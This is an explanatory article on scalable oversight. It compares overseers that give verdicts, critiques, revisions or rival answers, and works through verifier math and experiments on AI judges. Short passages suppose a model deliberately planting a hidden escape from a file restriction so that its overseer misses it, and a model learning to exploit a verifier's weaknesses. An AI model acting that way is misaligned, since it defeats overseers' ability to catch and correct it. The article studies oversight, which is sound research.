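# Should AI overseers only judge outputs, or also propose alternatives?

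## The roles an overseer can play

An AI overseer is a model or a person that checks the work of an AI system. The work may be a computer program, an answer to a medical question, or an action proposed by a software agent. Some overseers give only a verdict. Others explain what is wrong, rewrite the work, or redo the task themselves and offer the result as an alternative. These roles require different skills, and the differences matter most when the overseen system is more capable than its overseer.

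### Why AI systems check other AI systems

The most capable language models are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that would earn high ratings. The method works because it is usually faster and easier for people to evaluate an output than to produce an ideal one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that, as models improve, even seasoned experts would become unable to judge their outputs reliably.

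The quantity of output causes trouble sooner. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes coding systems that write more than people can thoroughly review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision does not scale easily because an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. An AI reviewer plainly helps with speed, but it is much less clear whether it helps with expertise, since it may know less than the system it reviews. It may also share that system's weaknesses, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes in discussing the use of AI agents to monitor other agents.

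Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising work that the supervisor could not easily do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016 it meant using a limited amount of human oversight well. By 2022 it meant supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The term now covers limits on the supervisor's ability as well as time. The supervisor need not be human, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows for any weak evaluator, which covers a small model watching a large one.

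The definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as the forms that supervision can take. Labels and rewards are verdicts, and a critique is an explanation. The list does not include rewritten work or rival answers.

Many of the best-known proposals are meant to make judging easier. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Other schemes split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, then combine the results, though *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether such schemes work for research tasks without definite right answers. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* identified no documented case of a frontier lab using protocols of this kind in production, although simpler AI reviewers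 already check code at AI companies every day.

### One function, four roles

A small programming task shows what an overseer can do. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, wrote a set of exercises that invite security mistakes. One asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. McAleese and colleagues later used the exercise to illustrate an AI critic at work on an answer from ChatGPT. The careless answer boils down to this:

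```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(full_path)
```

The code finds the file's full path and checks whether it begins with `/safedir`. The check correctly accepts `/safedir/notes.txt` and rejects `/etc/passwd`. But it also accepts `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, which is in a different folder. A symbolic link (a file system shortcut) inside the folder can also point to a file elsewhere.

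Professional programmers make the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes it in a file server written for AI models, which could expose files outside an allowed folder if their paths started with the same characters as the folder's path. *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as high, with a score of 7.3.

In the **verdict-only role**, the overseer only accepts, rejects, scores or ranks outputs. It might reject the function, give it three out of ten, or rank it below another draft. The overseen system then gets a signal that something is wrong, but no information about what. Some verdict-only overseers reason at length before they judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that write out their reasoning before they answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". Such a verifier might even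 solve the whole task, but its role is still verdict-only if it passes on only the verdict.

In the **critique role**, the overseer identifies what is wrong and the overseen system decides how to change it, so the repair can be incomplete even when the critique is right about every flaw. The critic in the example from McAleese and colleagues warned about similarly named folders and symbolic links. It also recommended `os.path.commonpath`, a Python function that compares paths folder by folder instead of letter by letter. Switching to `commonpath` alone would fix the `/safedir_old` problem but not the symbolic link problem, because the function does not follow links. The system would also have to find out where each link leads, for instance with `os.path.realpath`, before comparing paths.

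An overseer in the **revision role** fixes the output itself. For example, it might add a missing step to a function, correct a comparison and return working code. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this task. In conditional refinement, the model writes a new answer that addresses a given critique. In direct refinement, it improves the answer without a critique. The flaw may then never be stated, so anyone who wants to know why the answer changed has to infer the reason by comparing the two versions.

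In the **alternative-generating role**, the overseer goes further and produces its own answer to the task, perhaps without looking at the original. Suppose it uses another Python tool, `is_relative_to`, which also compares paths folder by folder. The new function correctly rejects `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, but it accepts `/safedir/../etc/passwd` because `is_relative_to` doesn't treat the two dots as "go up one folder". The original code handled that case correctly. Since the alternative fixes one flaw but introduces another, it needs as much checking as the first draft did.

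A rival function can be useful even if it is only run in tests. Given the same test paths, the two functions disagree on the `/safedir_old` path and the two-dots path, and each disagreement exposes a real flaw. Comparison finds only the mistakes that the two authors do not share, so it misses the symbolic link, which both functions let through.

### Finding, writing and deciding

Discussions of oversight often conflate the questions of who finds the flaw, who writes the replacement, and who decides what to use. The overseer's role determines who writes the replacement, but only partly determines who decides what to use.

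| Role | Who finds the flaw | Who writes the replacement | Who decides what to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | The overseer, without describing it | The overseen system | Usually the overseer |
| Critique | The overseer | The overseen system | The overseen system, or a separate judge |
| Revision | The overseer, sometimes without naming it | The overseer | The overseer by default, or a separate judge |
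| Alternative-generating | Possibly nobody | The overseer | A person, another model, a fixed rule, or the overseer |

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them. If a critic has no power to block the file function, the code can still go into service after the critic has described its flaw perfectly. An overseer does not need to be able to write code to have that power.

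There is also a case for separating the decision to approve work from doing the work. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) have a separate agent approve risky actions, on the grounds that an agent under pressure to finish its task will tend to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The same reasoning applies to an overseer choosing between the original output and a replacement it wrote, so the choice can be left to a different judge. Human auditors have independence rules for much the same reason.

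Treating these questions as one also makes failures hard to diagnose. Suppose a model criticises an answer, rewrites it and submits the rewrite, and the results get worse. The model may have missed the real flaw, found it but repaired it badly, or wrongly discarded a sound first draft. These faults need different remedies, and the final score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

### Oversight in training and oversight in use

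An overseer's output can shape the model during training or affect a single result when the model is in use. For example, a model might write a careless path check that doesn't properly confine a program's file access. An overseer that approves the check in use leaves a security hole in one program. But if an overseer keeps rewarding such checks in training, the model learns to confine file access that way and will produce the same hole for everyone who asks.

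The overseer's role also affects what the model learns from. A verdict can serve as a reward, and a revision or rival answer as an example to imitate. A model that imitates the overseer's answers also picks up its habits, including any bad ones. With a critique, the model can correct its own answer, and the training data may then include the corrected answer, the critique or both.

Trębacz and colleagues argue in their 2025 work on code review that training and daily use call for different overseers. It is acceptable for a checker used in training to be over-sensitive, and it can have extra information about the task. A reviewer in daily use has to guess what the programmer intended, and people will stop using it if it raises too many false alarms. Training also gives the model many chances to discover what the overseer misses. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference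 Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

### Measuring an overseer

Take 100 drafts of the file function, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong, and an overseer that accepts or rejects each one.

The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts. If it accepts 54 of the 60 correct drafts, its TPR is 90%.

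The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. If it accepts 8 of the 40 wrong drafts, its FPR is 20%. Zhou and colleagues instead report the true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, which would be 80% here. In both terms, "positive" means "accepted". Programmers often use "positive" to mean that a tool has raised an alarm, so in a discussion of bug-finding tools, a "false positive" may be a correct program flagged by mistake.

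The **generator–verifier gap** is the amount by which a model's ability to recognise good answers exceeds its ability to produce them. For example, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which gives this example, distinguishes such factual gaps from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic gaps, where a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. The file function has something like a computational gap, but only for showing that it is unsafe, which takes a single bad path. To show that it is safe, the overseer must rule out every bad path.

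Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the gap by what it can buy. Let J be the average quality of a generator's outputs, *f* the generator and *g* the verifier. Then

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f* after filtering or reweighting by *g*'s scores) − J(*f*).

In the example, the overseer accepts 62 drafts, of which 54 are correct. Filtering raises the share of correct drafts from 60% to 87%, a gap of 27 points. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its verifier, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement.

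**Resampling** means drawing fresh answers until the overseer accepts one, or drawing several and keeping the best-rated (best-of-N). Both methods give an overseer that only judges outputs a supply of replacements without requiring it to write code. With the overseer above, each draft has a 62% chance of acceptance, so getting an accepted draft takes about 1.6 attempts on average. Rejecting a correct draft leads to another attempt, but accepting a wrong one ends the search and puts that draft into use. Best-of-N always returns an answer, even when every draft is bad.

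The **capability gap** is how much stronger the overseen system is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express it in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. They treat oversight as a contest in which the overseen system tries to get something past the overseer, and the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the overseen system's rating in that contest minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues keep separate ratings for general ability and for skill in a particular contest, since a model can be well behind in general and less far behind at spotting a bad path check.

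### What it means for a role to fail

Robustness is how well each role works as the capability gap widens. A role has failed when the work people end up using is no better than it would have been without the overseer. Critique, revision and alternatives take more compute than a verdict, so they should also lead to better work than the same overseer would achieve by giving only verdicts with the same computing budget.

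An overseer's verdict stops being useful when its false positive rate equals its true positive rate, meaning it accepts wrong drafts as often as correct ones. Suppose 60 of 100 code drafts are correct. An overseer that accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 90% of the wrong ones passes 54 correct drafts and 36 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted drafts are correct, the same share as before the check. People may trust the accepted code more because an overseer checked it, even though it is no more likely to be correct.

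An overseer that writes can do more direct damage. Suppose an overseer in the revision role repairs 60% of the faulty functions it sees and breaks 5% of the sound ones. When the overseen system gets 80 functions in 100 right, the overseer repairs 12 and breaks 4. When a better system gets 95 right, the same overseer repairs 3 and breaks nearly 5. It now does net harm, though its skill has not changed. The example probably understates the harm, because the flaws that remain in a stronger system's work are likely to be harder to repair. A critic can do similar harm by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, if the overseen system then changes sound work to fix it. A rival answer does harm whenever it replaces a better original.

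All this assumes that the overseen system makes honest mistakes. Bowman and colleagues also want oversight to work when a model deliberately misleads its supervisors. A model trying to leave a way out of `/safedir` would avoid the obvious prefix check and choose a flaw that its overseer was unlikely to test for. An overseer's record on accidental bugs may therefore overstate its ability to catch deliberate ones.

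Nobody can yet test these roles on systems that exceed human ability in every area. Bowman and colleagues use a substitute called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where a model outperforms ordinary participants but not experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result at the end. Oversight has failed if the participants are confident in work that the experts find wrong.

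## What theory says about judging and producing

An overseer weaker than the system it checks can help only if judging the work takes less skill than doing it. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea, and some AI researchers have based oversight plans on it. Others think it fails for many of the most important tasks.

### The case that checking is easier

Suppose a delivery firm wants a route that visits every customer exactly once and returns to the depot, using only roads its vans may enter. Mathematicians call this a Hamiltonian cycle. To check a proposed route, someone reads through it and confirms that each road is allowed and that no customer is missing or repeated. Finding a route can mean trying an enormous number of orderings, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every map.

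The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can also solve quickly. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

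Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that judging is easier than producing well beyond mathematics. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most quantitative example is the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot.

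In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that the advantage of checking over producing varies by task. A sudoku solution takes far less time to check than to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code.

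Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI systems should surpass their overseers fastest on tasks where a simple verdict works well. That is fairly good news for verdict-only oversight, though it helps little with tasks that are hard to verify, such as the diet example.

### Tasks that lack the asymmetry

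NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy in general. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Leike also acknowledges exceptions, such as handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. When Leike repeated this example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures, by contrast, are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them.

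John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) makes a broader objection. The post contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to delegate much of AI safety work to AI systems. Wentworth thinks most household goods are bad in ways their owners don't notice. For example, an awkward desk and chair give someone a sore neck hours later, and they may never work out why. Buyers don't avoid faults they can't see, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects delegated safety research to go wrong in the same way.

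A comment under the post gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves one's own long-term values, a task nobody could write down a test for. Another commenter replies that this isn't a hard problem in the computer science sense, because nobody has stated it precisely enough to make it a computational problem. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help an overseer who still has to judge whether the choice was good.

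A different reply matters more for the choice between roles. One commenter doesn't much care about hidden faults in a fridge unless building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. Wentworth's examples show that buyers can judge products poorly, but not that they could do better by making the products themselves. In answer to a related criticism, Wentworth says the argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to verify, because a single property that nobody can check is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it.

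Making something new sometimes avoids the need to check such a property. Leike considers code that can't be run safely before review because it might contain a trojan. Rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw, because an author can stick to simple constructions while a reviewer has to understand whatever code was submitted. This is probably the best theoretical argument for an overseer that produces alternatives, but it assumes that the overseer can do the task. If a firm uses a stronger model because its trusted model can't write the program, it has no trusted version to fall back on.

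The critique role requires less of the overseer. It may be hard to discover that a file function opens `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, but once a critic has named that path, whoever makes the decision can easily confirm the flaw by running the function once.

### Judging without being able to produce

A model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this in a case where it seems least likely. A reward model scores answers. In an implicit reward model, the score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write an answer than the original model was:

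score(*x*, *y*) = β · ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)],

where *x* is the task, *y* the answer, π the trained model, π_ref the original model and β a fixed positive number. The only way to raise an answer's score is to make the model more likely to write it, so one might expect a good judge of this kind to be a good author as well.

Razin and colleagues call such a model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one. They prove that a model can be such a verifier even if training multiplies its total probability of producing a correct answer by at most e^(δ/β). For example, if δ equals β and the original model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can judge every answer correctly and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

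They also trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of the points in a network. On new networks it ranked the correct ordering above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct cycle itself. This shows that a model can, in principle, judge answers well without being able to produce them. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as safety research, because the training relied on correct labels, which are easy to get for Hamiltonian cycles but scarce for research.

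Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, show that the timing of the verifier's checks also matters. In one example, a generator writes random zeros and ones, and the only acceptable output is a string of zeros. To produce a string of 20 zeros, the generator must write about 21 million digits on average if the verifier judges only finished strings, but only about 40 if the verifier can reject each digit as it appears.

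Their proof relies on the strong assumption that the verifier always knows whether a partial answer can still be completed successfully. For example, suppose the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the numbers. But someone who always knew whether a partial choice could still work could solve the whole problem by going through the list and keeping each number that leaves a solution possible. So for hard problems of this kind, judging partial answers perfectly is about as hard as solving the problem.

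### What a verdict cannot establish

An overseer can check that a delivery route is valid and 42 km long by following it on a map. That check doesn't show that the route is the shortest, because that depends on every other possible route. With a depot and just ten customers, there are about 1.8 million different loops.

A valid 38 km route proves that the 42 km route is not the shortest. It doesn't prove that 38 km is the shortest possible, but the firm now has a better route. An overseer that only inspects the original couldn't have supplied this evidence. The firm also doesn't need to trust the overseer's judgement, because it can measure both routes and keep the shorter one. A bad alternative wastes only the computing time spent on it.

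This benefit fades when the overseer's own routes are normally longer than the system's. Most alternatives then lose the comparison, and a losing alternative gives the overseer very little information about the original. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shorter route exists. If the overseer would find a shorter route 60% of the time when there is one, a failed search lowers the 50% to 29%. If the overseer would succeed only 2% of the time, a failed search lowers it only to 49.5%.

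The stronger system could supply the missing evidence, so the overseer would not have to find a route. If the system proved that every valid route is at least 41 km long, and the overseer could check the proof, the firm would know that its 42 km route was at most 1 km longer than the shortest one.

### Accepting claims only through reliable checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. A language model makes a claim, and a person with limited time asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. A persuasive explanation adds no evidence unless it leads to a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

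They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses and however much computing power it has. A wider capability gap therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee. Checks that qualify are hard to find, because someone has to establish how often each check could pass a false claim and how often the person might carry it out wrongly. A language model judge that is accurate on average doesn't qualify, since a stronger system could seek out the cases the judge gets wrong.

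One of their examples is a conference schedule with J requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, checking one at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. After *n* independent checks, a faulty schedule goes undetected with probability at most (1 − 1/J)^*n*. With 50 requirements and one violation, it takes 149 random checks to bring that probability below 5%, about three times the work of checking all 50 in order. Random checks are much more useful when any error shows up in many places.

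An overseer can test a claimed product of two large matrices (grids of numbers) with far less arithmetic than multiplying them takes. In a method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the claimed product, separately multiplies it by the two original matrices one after the other, and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32.

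More checks also give a true claim more chances to be rejected, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of each round's chance of going right. If that chance is 98% per round, the product is 90% for five rounds and 36% for fifty. They also ran simulations in which a second language model played the person and no check had a proven error rate. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

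### The ceiling on resampling

Most AI overseers have no such guarantee and simply accept some wrong answers. Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are correct. Correct accepted answers then make up *p*·TPR of all answers, and wrong accepted answers make up (1 − *p*)·FPR. So

accuracy among accepted answers = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR).

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define **verifier gain** as this figure minus *p*. Across 144 pairs of models, its predictions matched the results of actual resampling much more closely with ten attempts than with three.

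Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR. In the earlier example with 100 drafts, this ratio was 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so filtering raised the share of correct drafts from 60% to 87%. Further resampling won't raise that share, because every new draft brings the same risk of a wrong answer getting through.

An overseer that gives scores has a TPR and an FPR at each possible cut-off, and these pairs form its ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (2026) proves that this curve determines accuracy on each task, both for resampling until acceptance and for best-of-N. A stricter cut-off raises the ceiling only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

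Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on short programming tasks. They let models resample until their code passed the tasks' original tests, then checked the accepted code with much larger sets of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also turned every number into a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models were less accurate on the code that passed than GPT-4o was on its first attempt, so even unlimited resampling could not bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

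They also model what happens when some tasks are harder than others. In an example with values based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, 58% of tasks are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time, while it gets the other 42% right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A first draft that passes is then correct 84% of the time. If the tests reject the first draft, the task is probably hard, and a second draft that passes is correct only 58% of the time. If they reject the second draft too, a third draft that passes is correct 42% of the time.

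If attempts continue until every task has an accepted program, overall accuracy is 72%, compared with 84% for accepted first drafts. Accuracy is lower because the accepted programs then include those for hard tasks, which are accepted only after many attempts. An overseer could keep the 84% accuracy by accepting only first drafts and passing the other tasks to a person. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. The tests used to check programs in those experiments never rejected a correct one, so an overseer that sometimes does would need more attempts for each accepted answer.

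### When revision helps and when it harms

Resampling replaces an answer without using anything the overseer knows about its flaws. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple model to show what better feedback could add. Let p_cc be the chance that a correct answer is still correct after revision, and p_cw the chance that revision fixes a wrong one. Revising every answer once then gives

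new accuracy = *p*·p_cc + (1 − *p*)·p_cw.

Revision helps if it fixes more answers than it breaks, that is, if (1 − *p*)·p_cw is greater than *p*·(1 − p_cc). Rearranging gives the break-even accuracy:

*p** = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw).

Once the generator's accuracy is above *p**, revision lowers it. With p_cc = 0.9 and p_cw = 0.3, the break-even is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

Repeating the revision with the same probabilities moves every generator towards 75% correct, however good the original work was. One that starts at 10% goes to 36%, then 52%, then 61%. One that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then to 80%.

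The model also covers an overseer that ignores the original and always substitutes its own answer. If the overseer is right with probability *a*, whether or not the original was right, then p_cc, p_cw and the break-even all equal *a*. Automatic replacement therefore helps only if the overseer is better at the task than the system it oversees. Keeping the shorter of two delivery routes avoids this limit because the choice depends on a reliable measurement.

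Xie and colleagues simulate a generator that starts at 10% correct. They find that good critiques can make up for a weaker ability to pick the best answer, and that the benefit grows with repeated revision. But a generator that starts so low has plenty of room to improve. With their strong critic, a correct answer has a 0.9 chance of staying correct after a revision, and a wrong answer has a 0.3 chance of becoming correct. At those rates, a generator that started at 90% would get worse with each revision.

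A critic may do better than an overseer that rewrites the work, because it leaves the repair to the overseen system. A more capable system may make better use of correct critiques and ignore more of the mistaken ones, which would raise both p_cw and p_cc. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a trained critic improved the work of a stronger generator. But a critic still has to find the flaws, and a more capable system may leave flaws that are harder to find.

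### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that all tasks are equally hard and that the overseer has a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.5, a p_cc of 0.9 and a p_cw of 0.3. It can resample until it accepts an answer, revise every answer once, or revise only the answers it rejects.

| Generator's accuracy | Resample until accepted | Revise everything | Revise only rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 36% | 23% |
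| 50% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| 75% | 84% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 91% |

When the generator is right 10% of the time, revising everything is clearly best, because most answers are wrong and there are few correct ones to damage. Revising only rejected answers gives 23% accuracy, because the overseer accepts half of the wrong answers and never tries to fix them. Resampling does poorly because the new drafts are also usually wrong, but it overtakes revising everything once the generator is right about 39% of the time.

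When the generator is right 90% of the time, revising every answer breaks nine correct answers in every 100 and fixes three wrong ones. If the overseer revises only the answers it rejects, it breaks about one correct answer and fixes between one and two wrong ones. Judging first raises the break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, from 75% to about 94%, so even a poor judge can prevent much of the damage from revision. Resampling still does better, and it needs only about 1.2 drafts per accepted answer, compared with 1.9 when the generator is right 10% of the time.

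The example treats each new draft as independent of the last, though a model may repeat the same mistake. It also assumes that revision works equally well on accepted and rejected answers. In practice an overseer is probably better at fixing the flaws it notices, which would make selective revision work better than it does in the example.

The most important assumption is that the FPR stays at 0.5 as the generator improves. A stronger generator may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and Lu and colleagues found that the FPR depends on which model is judging which. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, an FPR of 0.8 would reduce accuracy after resampling from 94% to 91%. At an FPR of 0.9, resampling has no benefit, and above that it lowers accuracy. If the mistakes were also harder to fix, and p_cw fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the break-even accuracy for revising everything would drop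 from 75% to 50%, and revision would lower the same generator's accuracy from 90% to 82%.

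## Tests of AI judges that give only a verdict

An overseer that accepts half of all wrong answers can still improve a strong generator's work, as long as that share doesn't rise as the generator improves. Experiments suggest it usually does. The size of the increase depends partly on how similar the two models are and on the type of task.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

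Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and judges, on about 4,400 questions from 12 benchmarks (standard test sets) in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning. The judges didn't see the correct answers. In mathematics, the false positive rate (FPR) of one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, meaning the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for a fairly weak generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and 83% for a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

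Even if this judge accepted every correct answer, filtering could at most triple the odds of a correct answer for the weaker generator and raise them by a fifth for the stronger one. Raising the odds by a fifth would take a generator that was right 90% of the time to about 92%.

Those two figures may exaggerate the effect of strength, because the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and related models often miss each other's mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues saw the same decline for nearly every judge in all three subject areas, including judges that reason at length. They also compared the generators only on questions that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the decline isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder questions.

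The most likely explanation is that strong models contradict themselves less when they make mistakes. A weak model often contradicts itself within a few lines, but a strong one might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving no contradiction for a judge to find.

Judges accepted more of the correct answers when questions were easy, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear relation to difficulty. This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard questions, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. In these cases the judge has already produced an alternative, but nobody else can use it. If it gave its solution with the verdict, someone could at least see that the mistake was the judge's.

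Using a stronger judge has limited benefit. Models that were better at answering questions were generally better at judging answers, but on hard mathematics questions the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges. When the generator was strong, or the questions were very easy or very hard, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o had little advantage.

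Judges helped generators of weak to middling ability most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. However, the judges helped the strongest generators least, and those are the ones for which oversight matters most.

### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues measured how much models could improve their results by filtering their own answers. Each model answered every question 128 times, judged each answer, and kept those it rated highly. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every judging method, even though some of their answers were correct.

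Among larger models, the trend depended on how Song and colleagues measured the gap. When models reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. A larger model may remove a greater share of its mistakes without gaining more points, because it has fewer mistakes to remove.

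A more relevant test for oversight is to have one model judge another. Song and colleagues found that the gain increased with the judge's size and decreased with the generator's. There was sometimes no gain when a small model judged a larger one.

They also tried four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle because the judge only has to confirm that no number repeats in a row, column or box. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the three smaller models in the same series gained essentially nothing, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular judge.

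Lu and colleagues appear to contradict the finding that self-checking improves with scale. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including newer models trained to reason at length, and the strongest of these gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Checking answers from other models in the same family worked somewhat better, and checking answers from a different family worked best. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in the same family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

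They argue that reasoning models already check their own work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for its mistakes, it will probably find fewer when it checks again. Song and colleagues used older models without reasoning training, so both results could be right. The evidence for the explanation is fairly weak, though, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything properly.

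Similarity between models probably matters as well. Lu and colleagues compared the wording and content of the two models' solutions in 108 pairings of a generator with a judge from another model family. The more alike the solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted and the less it improved the results. So it makes sense to choose an overseer partly for how differently it approaches problems, since even the most capable model available may be a poor choice for checking a close relative.

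Judges also helped more with logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. They helped relatively little with matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a quick way to check a product. Freivalds's random test is a quick way to do so, but it helps only if the judge uses it.

### Recognising facts

Judging an answer to a factual question seems to be little easier than giving one, apparently because both require the same knowledge. Song and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2 on trivia questions, and the largest answered 41% correctly. Filtering the answers changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

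Davidson and colleagues found that models can often recognise a fact before they can recall it. They trained eight fairly small models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the name of a medicine that cures an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could reliably produce the right answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their recall deteriorated much faster than their recognition.

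The same gap appears in much larger models, mainly for facts they partly know. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and only 12% of false ones. If it could judge its own answers at those rates, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. It was good at both recalling and judging well-documented facts, but at neither for obscure ones.

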